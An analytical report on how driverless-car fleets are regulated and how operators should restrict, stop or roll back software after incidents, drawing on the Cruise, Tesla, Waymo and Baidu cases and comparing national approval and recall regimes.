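The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows unlimited numbers of vehicles, but so far only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The maximum speed is 30 km/h. The approval authority sets pass and fail criteria, which is stricter than the UN approach. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD). Parking areas are simple enough for a fixed list of tests to cover much of what matters, which would be far harder for a city.

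China's industry ministry has the clearest power to refuse a planner update in advance. Under filing rules dating from 2022, manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry. Updates that involve automated driving functions at Level 3 or above also need its approval. A Level 3 system needs a person to take over when it signals, while a Level 4 system needs no such person within its ODD.

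In February 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator issued a joint notice tightening control of software updates. Manufacturers must test software fully before sending it out, and may not use updates to conceal defects. The manufacturer must go through the ministry in both versions of the example, and if the new planner corrects a safety defect, it must also file a recall plan with the market regulator.

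China has also published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told UNECE that the national rules would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for vehicles that can drive themselves. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and a service without a driver also needs a licensed operator. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. These companies commit a criminal offence if they give false safety information or withhold important safety information from the regulator.

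Most of the Act depends on detailed regulations. These must set out which updates a company has to report and how long it must wait before sending them. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small driverless taxi pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until the main scheme is in place, it will not be fully settled who in Britain could refuse the retrained planner.

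### Does recall law suit software?

Recall law developed around products that were finished when they left the factory. If a batch of brake hoses was faulty, the manufacturer had to find every car, persuade its owner to visit a workshop and replace the part. An operator of driverless cars, however, can replace their planning software overnight. In February 2023 Elon Musk complained that the word "recall" was wrong for an over-the-air update.

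The 60-day limit for notifying owners of a recall fits poorly with monthly software releases, because the fleet may have moved on by two releases before the limit expires. When the operator owns all the cars, it has to notify itself. The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor guide to danger, since a minor fault in shared software affects the entire fleet.

The legal distinction between a defect and an improvement creates a more serious problem. The operator in the example must file a recall if it determines that the old planner was dangerous, but not if it considers the new one a refinement. A company that investigates its faults thoroughly will therefore file more recalls than one that retrains every month without investigating why the old planner failed. Recall law also applies to the faulty release after the event, and does not require anyone outside the company to test the replacement.

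Defenders of recalls can point to the information the filings have made public. Tesla's report on the rolling stop and Waymo's reports on school buses and construction zones gave reasons for the cars' behaviour, not just a list of incidents. Without the duty to file, the companies could have fixed these faults and described the updates as general improvements.

The duty to remedy matters even when the remedy is easy to send. Tesla could have disabled the rolling stop remotely at any time, but it did so only after meeting a regulator that had the power to order a recall. A company may keep a dangerous function because it likes how the car drives with it, or because it doubts the danger, even if it could send an update quickly.

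The critics are right about the letters to owners and probably about the word "recall". Their case for abandoning the filing is much weaker, because an instant repair leaves little evidence unless someone has to describe it. An ADS filing would be more useful if it named the releases that introduced and removed the fault, so that investigators could match them with crash reports. The lack of any outside check on the new planner is a reason to add one for major changes, which a regulator could do while keeping recalls.

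### The retrained planner in each system

The table compares the systems as they stood in November 2026, or as planned where they were not yet in force.

| System | Before the update | Afterwards | Who can refuse or stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Manufacturer assesses the change and asks for an extension if it affects an approval | Keeps records for the authority | Approval authority, if an extension is needed | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |
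| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case and audited safety management; threshold for updates still under discussion | Short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | Expected in force in January 2027 unless over one-fifth of members object |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on national law | Monitoring and reporting under national law | Depends on national law | Approved June 2026; needs national adoption |
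| US federal law | No approval or notice | Recall report within 5 working days of determining a defect; serious crashes within 5 days | Nobody in advance; NHTSA can order a recall | In force |
| California | DMV approval if the ODD grows | DMV can investigate | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | New rules since April 2026 |
| European Union | Manufacturer reports changes to approved information without delay | In-service reporting; recall if dangerous | Approval authority | In force, with a limit of 1,500 a year per type except for valet parking |
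| China | Filing, and ministry approval for Level 3 and above | Recall plan if it corrects a defect | Industry ministry | Update rules in force; ADS standard applies from July 2027 |
| Great Britain | Depends on regulations under the 2024 Act | Duty not to withhold safety information | Government can vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

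## When should a fleet be restricted, stopped or rolled back?

Regulators can suspend a permit or order a recall, but the operator usually learns of an incident first. For the first few hours, it has to decide alone whether thousands of other cars should keep driving, often based on one event and a partial recording.

### The first hours, in order

If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the first priority is to care for the people at the scene. A remote worker calls an ambulance, talks to bystanders through the car's speakers and keeps the car still until someone confirms that nobody is underneath it.

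Staff then preserve the evidence. They lock the sensor recordings, which the car might otherwise overwrite, and copy the perception and planning outputs, the remote assistance messages and the server logs. They record the hash of the exact release, including its models, settings and maps. They also block updates to that car, because an automatic update could erase the software that investigators need.

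Staff then look for other cars exposed to the same condition. If rain seems to matter, they look for cars running the same software release in wet districts, or for all cars running that release if nobody yet knows what matters. The next step is containment, which means reducing the danger before anyone knows the cause, for example by keeping those cars off wet roads. If the search takes more than a few minutes, it is better to restrict too many cars at first and lift the restriction on some later.

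The operator then tells the police, the city and the regulators what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will report again. American law allows five days to report a serious crash, but a city needs to hear sooner if the same cars are still on its streets.

Diagnosis follows, starting with a replay of the recording through the approved release. The fix goes through change control, and the cars return to service a few at a time once two people have agreed to lift the restriction.

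With enough staff, many of these steps can be done at the same time. The order matters most when two steps conflict, because a quick fix can overwrite the evidence, and waiting for a diagnosis leaves other people exposed to the fault.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors, got much of this sequence wrong. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

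On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a manoeuvre to pull over out of traffic, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because it detected abnormal wheel movement, but it did not recognise that a person was trapped. Had it not detected the wheel movement, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it almost certainly made her injuries worse.

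| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connected while the car was still pulling over |
| 2 minutes | A bystander called the emergency services; Koopman found no sign that Cruise ever did |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews asked remote staff to keep the car where it was |
| 20 minutes | Cruise's incident team labelled the crash minor |
| 45 minutes | Contractors at the scene noted that the car had moved after the crash |
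| 2 hours | Cruise changed the label to major |
| 6.3 hours | A message to the crisis team stated clearly that the car had pulled forward with the pedestrian under it |

Remote staff could see and hear the event almost at once, but the crisis team had to discover for itself that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's staff did not follow its written response plan because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman also found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or the communication logs, apart from a data download from the car. The timeline may be too favourable to Cruise, since parts of the reports are blacked out and the investigators interviewed nobody outside the company.

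Cruise kept its driverless fleet operating after the crash, which its chief executive considered an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a three-week review of driving data and simulations. On 26 October the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and paused the fleet.

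If all 950 recalled driving systems had each covered 150 miles a day (an assumed figure), they would have driven about 3.4 million miles in those 24 days. The chance of another such collision would have been about 3% to 29%. Cruise's chief executive may therefore have been right that the event was rare, but nobody at the company had that estimate when he made the decision.

A rollback would probably not have helped. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) dates the affected software back to October 2021, so two years of earlier releases could have had the same fault. A narrower measure would have been to make every car stay where it was after a collision, which the software already did in some cases. Some cars would then have blocked a lane after a minor bump, but that seems acceptable while the company was still investigating. Cruise did not say whether it could have imposed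 this without a new release. The eventual remedy was an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October.

Cruise did worse at notifying the authorities. It showed city officials the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the department that day ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise's investigators attributed the gap in what the department saw partly to a poor internet connection, but they did not interview the department's staff. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that its vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

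Technical problems also kept NHTSA staff from seeing the dragging during their video meeting. Cruise sent the agency the complete footage later that day, but omitted the dragging from its written report and from a second report ten days after the crash. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time of these discussions. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Cruise also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

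### If someone may have tampered with the software

When staff suspect tampering, they can no longer assume that the previous release is safe to restore, because it may contain the same alteration. They also can no longer trust the credentials that signed it.

Investigators have to establish the earliest date an intruder could have had access. The operator can return to a release from before that date if its hash matches a copy staff kept offline. People who had no part in approving the suspect release should make this comparison. Staff should revoke the suspect credentials before sending the cars anything new.

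Installing a release overwrites part of a car's storage and may destroy evidence, so staff should first take a few affected cars out of service and copy everything on them. Investigators should also check the server logs against the hashes that an outside party holds.

Suspected tampering is also a stronger reason to stop the fleet, because an attacker could trigger a backdoor in many cars at once, and a long record without incidents is weak evidence that this won't happen. But the intruder might be able to send the stop command too, so staff should confirm it through a channel that doesn't depend on the suspect accounts, such as a phone call to a colleague whose voice they know.

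### Four responses and roll-forward

An operating restriction limits where, when or how a fleet may drive. The operator can also disable one function, stop the fleet, or return the cars to an earlier release (a rollback). The alternative to these four measures is a roll-forward, which corrects the fault with a new release. The speeds below are rough and depend on how the operator has built its systems.

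| Response | Speed | Risk that remains | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating restriction | Minutes, if cars take their limits from a server | The fault in conditions that staff failed to exclude | Some areas lose service, and other streets get more traffic |
| Disabling a function | Minutes, if a switch already exists | Whatever the function protected against | Other software may depend on it |
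| Stopping the fleet | Minutes to refuse new trips, an hour or more to clear the streets | Collisions with stopped cars | Stranded passengers and blocked roads |
| Rollback | Under an hour for a parked car that still holds the old release, longer if it must download it | Faults in the old release | Old software may not suit current maps or calibration, and may lack security fixes |
| Roll-forward | About a day for a simple, repeatable fault, perhaps weeks for a retrained model | The original fault until the fix arrives, and any new ones afterwards | Pressure to cut testing short |

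An operator can usually combine these measures. It can restrict the fleet within minutes, roll back the cars that return to the depot that night, and work on a corrected release over the following week.

### Tesla's withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

Tesla combined several responses over one weekend in October 2021. The software was FSD Beta 10.3, a version of the same supervised driver-assistance system that had the rolling-stop function. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released it to early-access drivers as firmware 2021.36.5.2 late on Saturday 23 October.

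The release introduced a communication fault between two chips that could occur when a car woke from a parked mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran irregularly and could estimate a negative speed for another vehicle, presumably as if it were approaching. The car might sound a collision warning or brake hard for no reason, which could cause a rear-end crash.

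Drivers began reporting false alarms on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, the company disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the "nearest available version", or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reliably reproduce the fault, had found its cause and had written a corrected release. They tested it overnight, then on Monday morning began sending it out and switched the braking function back on.

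Tesla decided on Tuesday to treat the matter as a recall and filed its report on Friday. By then, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled vehicles had the corrected release or a later one installed. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

This was a fast and sensible response, but few operators could fix a retrained driving model as quickly. The engineers could reproduce the fault at will and confirm that it was gone, whereas a retrained neural network may drive differently in scenes that nobody has thought to test. Disabling emergency braking was also easier to justify because a human driver could still brake. A driverless car would need another way to stop in an emergency, or would have to stay parked.

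Tesla could have exposed fewer drivers by sending the release to a few hundred first, although the first complaints might then have taken longer to arrive. Its filing does not give the number of cars that received each temporary measure, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction in risk came from the rollback.

### How a car returns to an earlier release

Many computers that accept over-the-air updates have two storage partitions, each large enough for a complete release. While the car runs from partition A, it installs the new release in partition B, then switches to B at the next restart. If B repeatedly fails to start, the bootloader goes back to A.

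This arrangement deals well with failed installations, but a release that starts correctly can still make a car drive badly. In that case, the operator has to order the rollback. The old release stays in partition A until the next update overwrites it, so a car can usually go back one release without a download. Going back two releases takes longer.

All the car's computers have to roll back together. If the planning computer rolled back and the perception computer did not, the planner might receive a list of objects in a format it had never used. The servers also have to support the older software, or a remote assistant may receive a question without the picture that goes with it.

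Maps cause a similar problem. Suppose the new release introduced a map code for a lane that changes direction at rush hour. The old software does not recognise the code and treats the lane as an ordinary one. The operator can avoid this by storing the matching map with each release, but an old map will not show more recent roadworks and closures.

A rollback should restore the old software but keep the current calibration data, converted to the old format if necessary. Calibration data describe the position and angle of each sensor on a particular car. If a workshop replaced the lidar last week, restoring last month's calibration file would give the software the angle of the discarded unit. An error of one degree shifts the perceived position of an object 50 metres away by nearly 90 centimetres, enough to make a parked car appear to be partly in the lane.

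### When version blocking prevents a rollback

The release counter that stops an attacker from reinstalling vulnerable software can also stop the operator from rolling back to an earlier version. Some chips enforce this limit in hardware, with a number that can only increase.

Suppose release 42 closes a security hole in release 41 and includes a new planner. Once cars have release 42, they will no longer install anything older. A week later, the new planner starts pulling out in front of motorcycles. Release 41 handled motorcycles well, but the cars can't return to it. A switch that turns off this rollback protection is a poor solution, because an attacker who reached the switch could restore the security hole across the fleet.

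Counting security fixes separately from ordinary releases solves part of the problem. If release 42 had changed only the planner, it would not need to raise the security number, and cars could go back to 41. This doesn't help when one release both changes the planner and fixes a security flaw, as in the example.

An operator can reverse a faulty update without restoring an old security hole by preparing a signed, pre-approved fallback release. Suppose release 42 replaces the planner in release 41 and fixes a security hole. Before sending out 42, the operator builds release 43, which combines the old planner from 41 with the security fix from 42. Engineers test 43 with the current maps and calibration format, the approver accepts it and the key holders sign it. If the new planner fails, the cars can accept 43 as an ordinary update because its number is higher and it has no known security hole.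 Their driving then returns to what it was before 42.

The operator can store the signed fallback in each car's spare partition, so that it can be used at any hour without waiting for the key holders. Where updates need official approval, the operator should get approval for the fallback in advance too. The fallback should be signed with keys kept separate from the everyday ones, because theft of the everyday keys could otherwise cast doubt on both the fallback and the release it replaces.

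A fallback can go out of date. If the fleet has started driving on faster roads since engineers tested release 41's planner, the cars have to leave those roads when they switch to it. Someone must also withdraw a fallback if the old planner turns out to have a serious fault. Preparing a fallback for every release would add a lot of testing, so it makes most sense for releases that close a security hole.

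### Comparing the old hazard with the new one

A rollback removes one set of faults and restores another. The operator can compare them by adding up, for each hazard,

expected harm = rate × severity × exposure

The rate is the number of failures per million miles in the relevant conditions. Severity is the average harm per failure, counting a minor injury as 1. Exposure is how many million miles the fleet drives in those conditions.

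The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet drives 18 million miles in 30 days, 0.9 million of them in heavy rain. The new release fails 20 times per million miles in heavy rain, and the old release yields too late to cyclists twice per million miles in any weather. Both kinds of failure have an average severity of 0.1.

Keeping the new release gives an expected harm of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. Rolling back gives 2 × 0.1 × 18 = 3.6, twice as much, even though the old fault is ten times rarer per mile.

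The operator could instead keep the new release but suspend driving in heavy rain. Suppose a tenth of the rainy miles remain because some cars cannot park before the rain starts, and 300 cars have to make an extra roadside stop with an average severity of 0.001. The total is 20 × 0.1 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.001 = 0.48.

The failure rate is the least reliable input to the decision to restrict, stop or roll back a fleet. In the first hours, the operator may have seen one failure in 50,000 miles of heavy rain. That suggests 20 failures per million miles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 111.

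| Choice | Harm if the rate is 0.5 | Harm if it is 20 | Harm if it is 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new release unchanged | 0.05 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Roll back | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Keep the new release out of heavy rain | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.3 |

The choice between keeping the new release and rolling back depends on how often the fault occurs, which nobody knows yet. The restriction is better than rollback at every rate in the range, and slightly worse than leaving the fleet alone only if the fault is very rare. The restriction is therefore the best first response here, and staff can revisit the decision when they have more data.

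If the fault in the old release, 41, merely irritated cyclists by making cars wait too long, with an average severity of 0.005, rolling back would do less harm (0.18) than the restriction. The restriction works only if staff have identified the right condition. If the cause were glare from wet roads, cars would keep failing after the rain stopped. When nobody can identify the condition and the old release is no safer, the remaining option is to stop the fleet.

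The sum leaves out some consequences, such as the risk to passengers who can't get a driverless taxi in the rain and will travel in other ways, some of them more dangerous. It also counts ten minor injuries as equal to one injury ten times as severe, which a reviewer may reasonably reject.

### San Francisco's power cut

The example gives each extra stop a very small severity. That may be fair for one car at the kerb on a quiet street, but not for hundreds of cars waiting at junctions during an emergency.

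On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble at the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions until a person replied.

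A small excess of requests can cause a long wait. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. The stopped cars also slow traffic, which can lead to more requests.

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reproduces the text). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi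 risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Lurie as saying that he had asked for the cars to leave the road immediately and that the company complied.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help.

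Waymo adds that some of those stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with this. But the percentage does not measure how long the cars stood in the road, and Waymo's representatives declined to tell supervisors how long at a hearing in March 2026.

Clearing the streets took time after Waymo suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. An operator therefore needs places to park its whole fleet that do not depend on the same electricity supply, and enough people to move the cars that can't move themselves.

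With hindsight, Waymo should have stopped accepting trips into the dark districts earlier, while its cars could still drive out. The growing queue of unanswered requests from the cars was a better warning than dark signals alone, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo has since set up an alert for a sudden rise in such requests. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that the cars send fewer requests there. That should shorten the queue, but the cars will have to handle some crossings correctly without a human check.

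### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, cars that the Chinese company Baidu runs as Apollo Go stopped in the streets of Wuhan. At least 100 were affected, out of more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, relays reports that other vehicles ran into stopped cars and that the emergency-call function failed in some of them.

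Police blamed a system failure. 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) more specifically attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which led the cars to carry out their minimal risk manoeuvre of stopping where they were. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, the cars behaved as intended, but their designers chose a response suited to one car with a broken radio without considering what would happen if a hundred lost contact together. The same article describes the final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, which would require a car's onboard system to handle lost communications.

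Authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences to any robotaxi company, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Competitors' existing services continued. Pausing new licences was a reasonable precaution while regulators did not know whether other fleets had the same weakness, and it did not leave more cars stopped on the road.

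Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu resumed paid rides in Wuhan in August, after four months of corrective work, according to ITBear's *百度旗下萝卜快跑武汉“重启* (2026). As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, so outsiders could not judge whether the corrections addressed it.

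## Did the software remedies of 2025 and 2026 work?

American operators have to disclose more about their faults than Baidu did after the Wuhan stoppage. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, filed at least seven software recalls. Most of the filings describe the fault, the dates of the company's decisions and the remedy, so readers can compare what the companies said they had fixed with how the cars behaved afterwards.

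A remedy can keep cars away from a danger or change how they drive when they meet it. Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes for as long as the restriction lasts. Judging whether new software works requires evidence from cars that have returned to the conditions where the danger arises.

### Waymo's freeway remedies

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first known problems with roadworks came in April 2026. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 20 April the company's Field Safety Committee, which can restrict the fleet or order an urgent fix, began reviewing the events. It limited freeway driving until Waymo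 had improved how its operation detected and responded to closures.

These measures did not prevent the next group of entries. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active roadworks. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. A second body, the Safety Board, was responsible for deciding on a recall. It reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June, within the legal limit of five working days.

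In the first version of the filing that NHTSA published, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". Its amended report of 2 July describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance warning of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The report contains no test results, so readers cannot tell how much the software improved.

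Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, but passengers in some cities may not have had freeway trips again until July. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* dates the return only to the summer.

The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, between the two groups, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes that change as an adjustment to where the system could operate. Waymo added further restrictions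 on 10 and 11 November.

Cars still entered closed lanes after the April measures, after the June software and after the adjustment of 6 November. California's DMV relied on this pattern when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the incursions kept happening, and Paoletto reports that the department took this view despite the corrective actions already in place.

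Two recent incidents prompted the order. Three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Highway 280, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked it.

Accounts of the Burlingame entries conflict. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV's spokesman dates them to 5 November, the day before the Highway Patrol incident. Rivers gives the same order of events, but the group of three in Waymo's recall filing is dated 9 November. There were probably two groups, the first among the eight earlier incidents, which would explain why Waymo made its change on 6 November. There may instead have been a single group, with one of the dates wrong. Engadget, however, reports that the three Burlingame cars entered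 on separate occasions.

The order covers driverless service and driverless testing on freeways. It lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", and the published accounts mention no numerical test for that. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, but plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Eleven days later, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

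The June update failed as a lasting remedy for cars entering closed freeway lanes, though some of the eleven autumn entries may not have been failures of the update itself. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because no other version could then drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, and the published accounts do not say which generation was driving in each incident. Any sixth-generation cars involved had never been part of the June recall, but Waymo ran both generations, and the danger to a road worker is the same with either.

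### How long a clean record has to be

If Waymo finishes new software and returns to freeways, the rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long it would have to wait before a clean record was meaningful evidence that the software works.

Eleven entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November is 0.275 a day. If entries were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed constant, the chance of seeing none in 11 days at that rate would be

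e^(−0.275 × 11) ≈ 0.049

which is just under 5%. After 11 clean days, Waymo could therefore claim some improvement with 95% confidence. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old level, or 0.0275 a day, it would need 3/0.0275, or about 109 days without an entry. The days since 11 November don't count towards either total, because the driverless cars have not been on freeways.

However, entries are not independent. On 18 May alone, seven cars made the same mistake in the same region. If a crew sets out cones in an arrangement that the software misreads, every car that arrives that night is likely to misread it too, so engineers learn little new from the later entries. The count also depends on how quickly staff notice the first entry and close the road on the fleet's map, so a faster response could reduce it without any improvement in the software.

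Counting work zones is therefore more reliable than counting cars. The published accounts don't give the number of work zones involved in the eleven autumn entries, so the last column below uses an assumed figure of four.

| | Counting 11 cars | Counting 4 work zones |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| Chance of 11 clean days with no improvement | 5% | 33% |
| Clean days needed to show any improvement | 11 | 30 |
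| Clean days needed to show a tenfold improvement | 109 | 300 |

Eleven quiet days could then easily be luck, and a tenfold improvement would take most of a year to demonstrate.

Waymo's summer record shows that a period without reported entries can be misleading. The published accounts mention none between 25 June, when the cars began to return, and 30 September, a period of 98 days. In the spring there had been 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or 0.34 a day. At the end of September, an analyst using the rule of three would have put the new rate below 3/98, or about 0.03 a day, and concluded that the June update had reduced the rate by a factor of at least eleven. Over the next 40 days, entries returned to about four-fifths of the spring rate.

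Counting each car separately exaggerated the improvement. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates. If each date counts as one event, the summer, which had no entries, represents a reduction by a factor of at least 2.6 instead of eleven. Even this smaller improvement had disappeared by October, so clustering can't be the whole explanation.

The assumption of constant exposure was probably wrong too. Waymo returned to freeways gradually, and the number of vehicles covered by its recalls grew by 16% between the June and November filings. By November its cars were using freeways in five regions, including the San Francisco Bay Area and Miami. There may also have been more roadworks in October than in August. Alternatively, a later release may have undone part of the June remedy. Outsiders cannot check this because the published accounts do not name the releases involved.

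That last possibility points to a problem with any 109-day test. A fleet that replaces its software every month would run three or four releases during the test, so a clean record could not be attributed to any one of them.

Counting the closed lanes that cars approach, instead of days, would solve much of this, because changes in season or fleet size would matter much less. If cars approached 3,000 closures of varied kinds without entering one, the error rate would be below about one in 1,000. The June filing includes no such figure, although Waymo could presumably get one from its driving records.

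The tests with a specialist in the car could supply this evidence before passengers return. If the test cars drive a twentieth as many freeway miles as the fleet did, they would need about six years to meet as many roadworks by chance as the fleet did in 109 days, so Waymo would have to send them to roadworks deliberately. It should also count every time the specialist takes over to keep the car out of a closed lane, because the car would otherwise have entered it.

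### School buses

NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's earlier fix for school buses worked. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which contained the change in prediction that made cars move off from stopped buses. The cars already moved aside for priority vehicles before the fault appeared. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced part of the increase to this fault. The Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall the software, after every affected car had received the correction.

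The filing mentions no interim restriction, such as keeping cars away from school routes at the start and end of the day. Meanwhile, police and schools were recording violations. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November that it linked to this fault.

The recall query that NHTSA opened on 9 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times. The same article reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six.

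The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents, even though the timing looks bad for it. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, and another 19 before the end of March. If the same number of incidents had occurred in each period, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. A proper comparison needs the date of each incident and the number of stopped buses the cars met, and the published accounts give neither.

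The incidents may also have had different causes. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it attributed to the fault it had diagnosed. A correction to the planner's priorities could have worked as intended and still not prevented the Austin incident of 12 January, in which a remote assistant's wrong answer released the car.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If enforcement stayed the same, this is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Before the fix, Waymo received 12 citations in about 37 school days. At that rate, it would have received about 32 in the roughly 100 school days between the start of April and the opening of the inquiry. Receiving none would suggest that the rate had fallen at least tenfold.

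However, a car can pass a stopped school bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first case in Waymo's own filing. The number of citations also depends on police and school districts, which may have changed how they enforce the law. Waymo could also have reduced the number by avoiding school routes, which would protect children without showing that the software had improved. The agency can test the claim by asking for every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus.

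If the improvement is real, it also appears to have come too late to show that the recall remedy worked. Waymo completed that remedy in November 2025, but in its statement it claims a clean record only from the following spring. Later releases, better answers from remote staff or new restrictions may have contributed more.

### Flooded roads and hidden police officers

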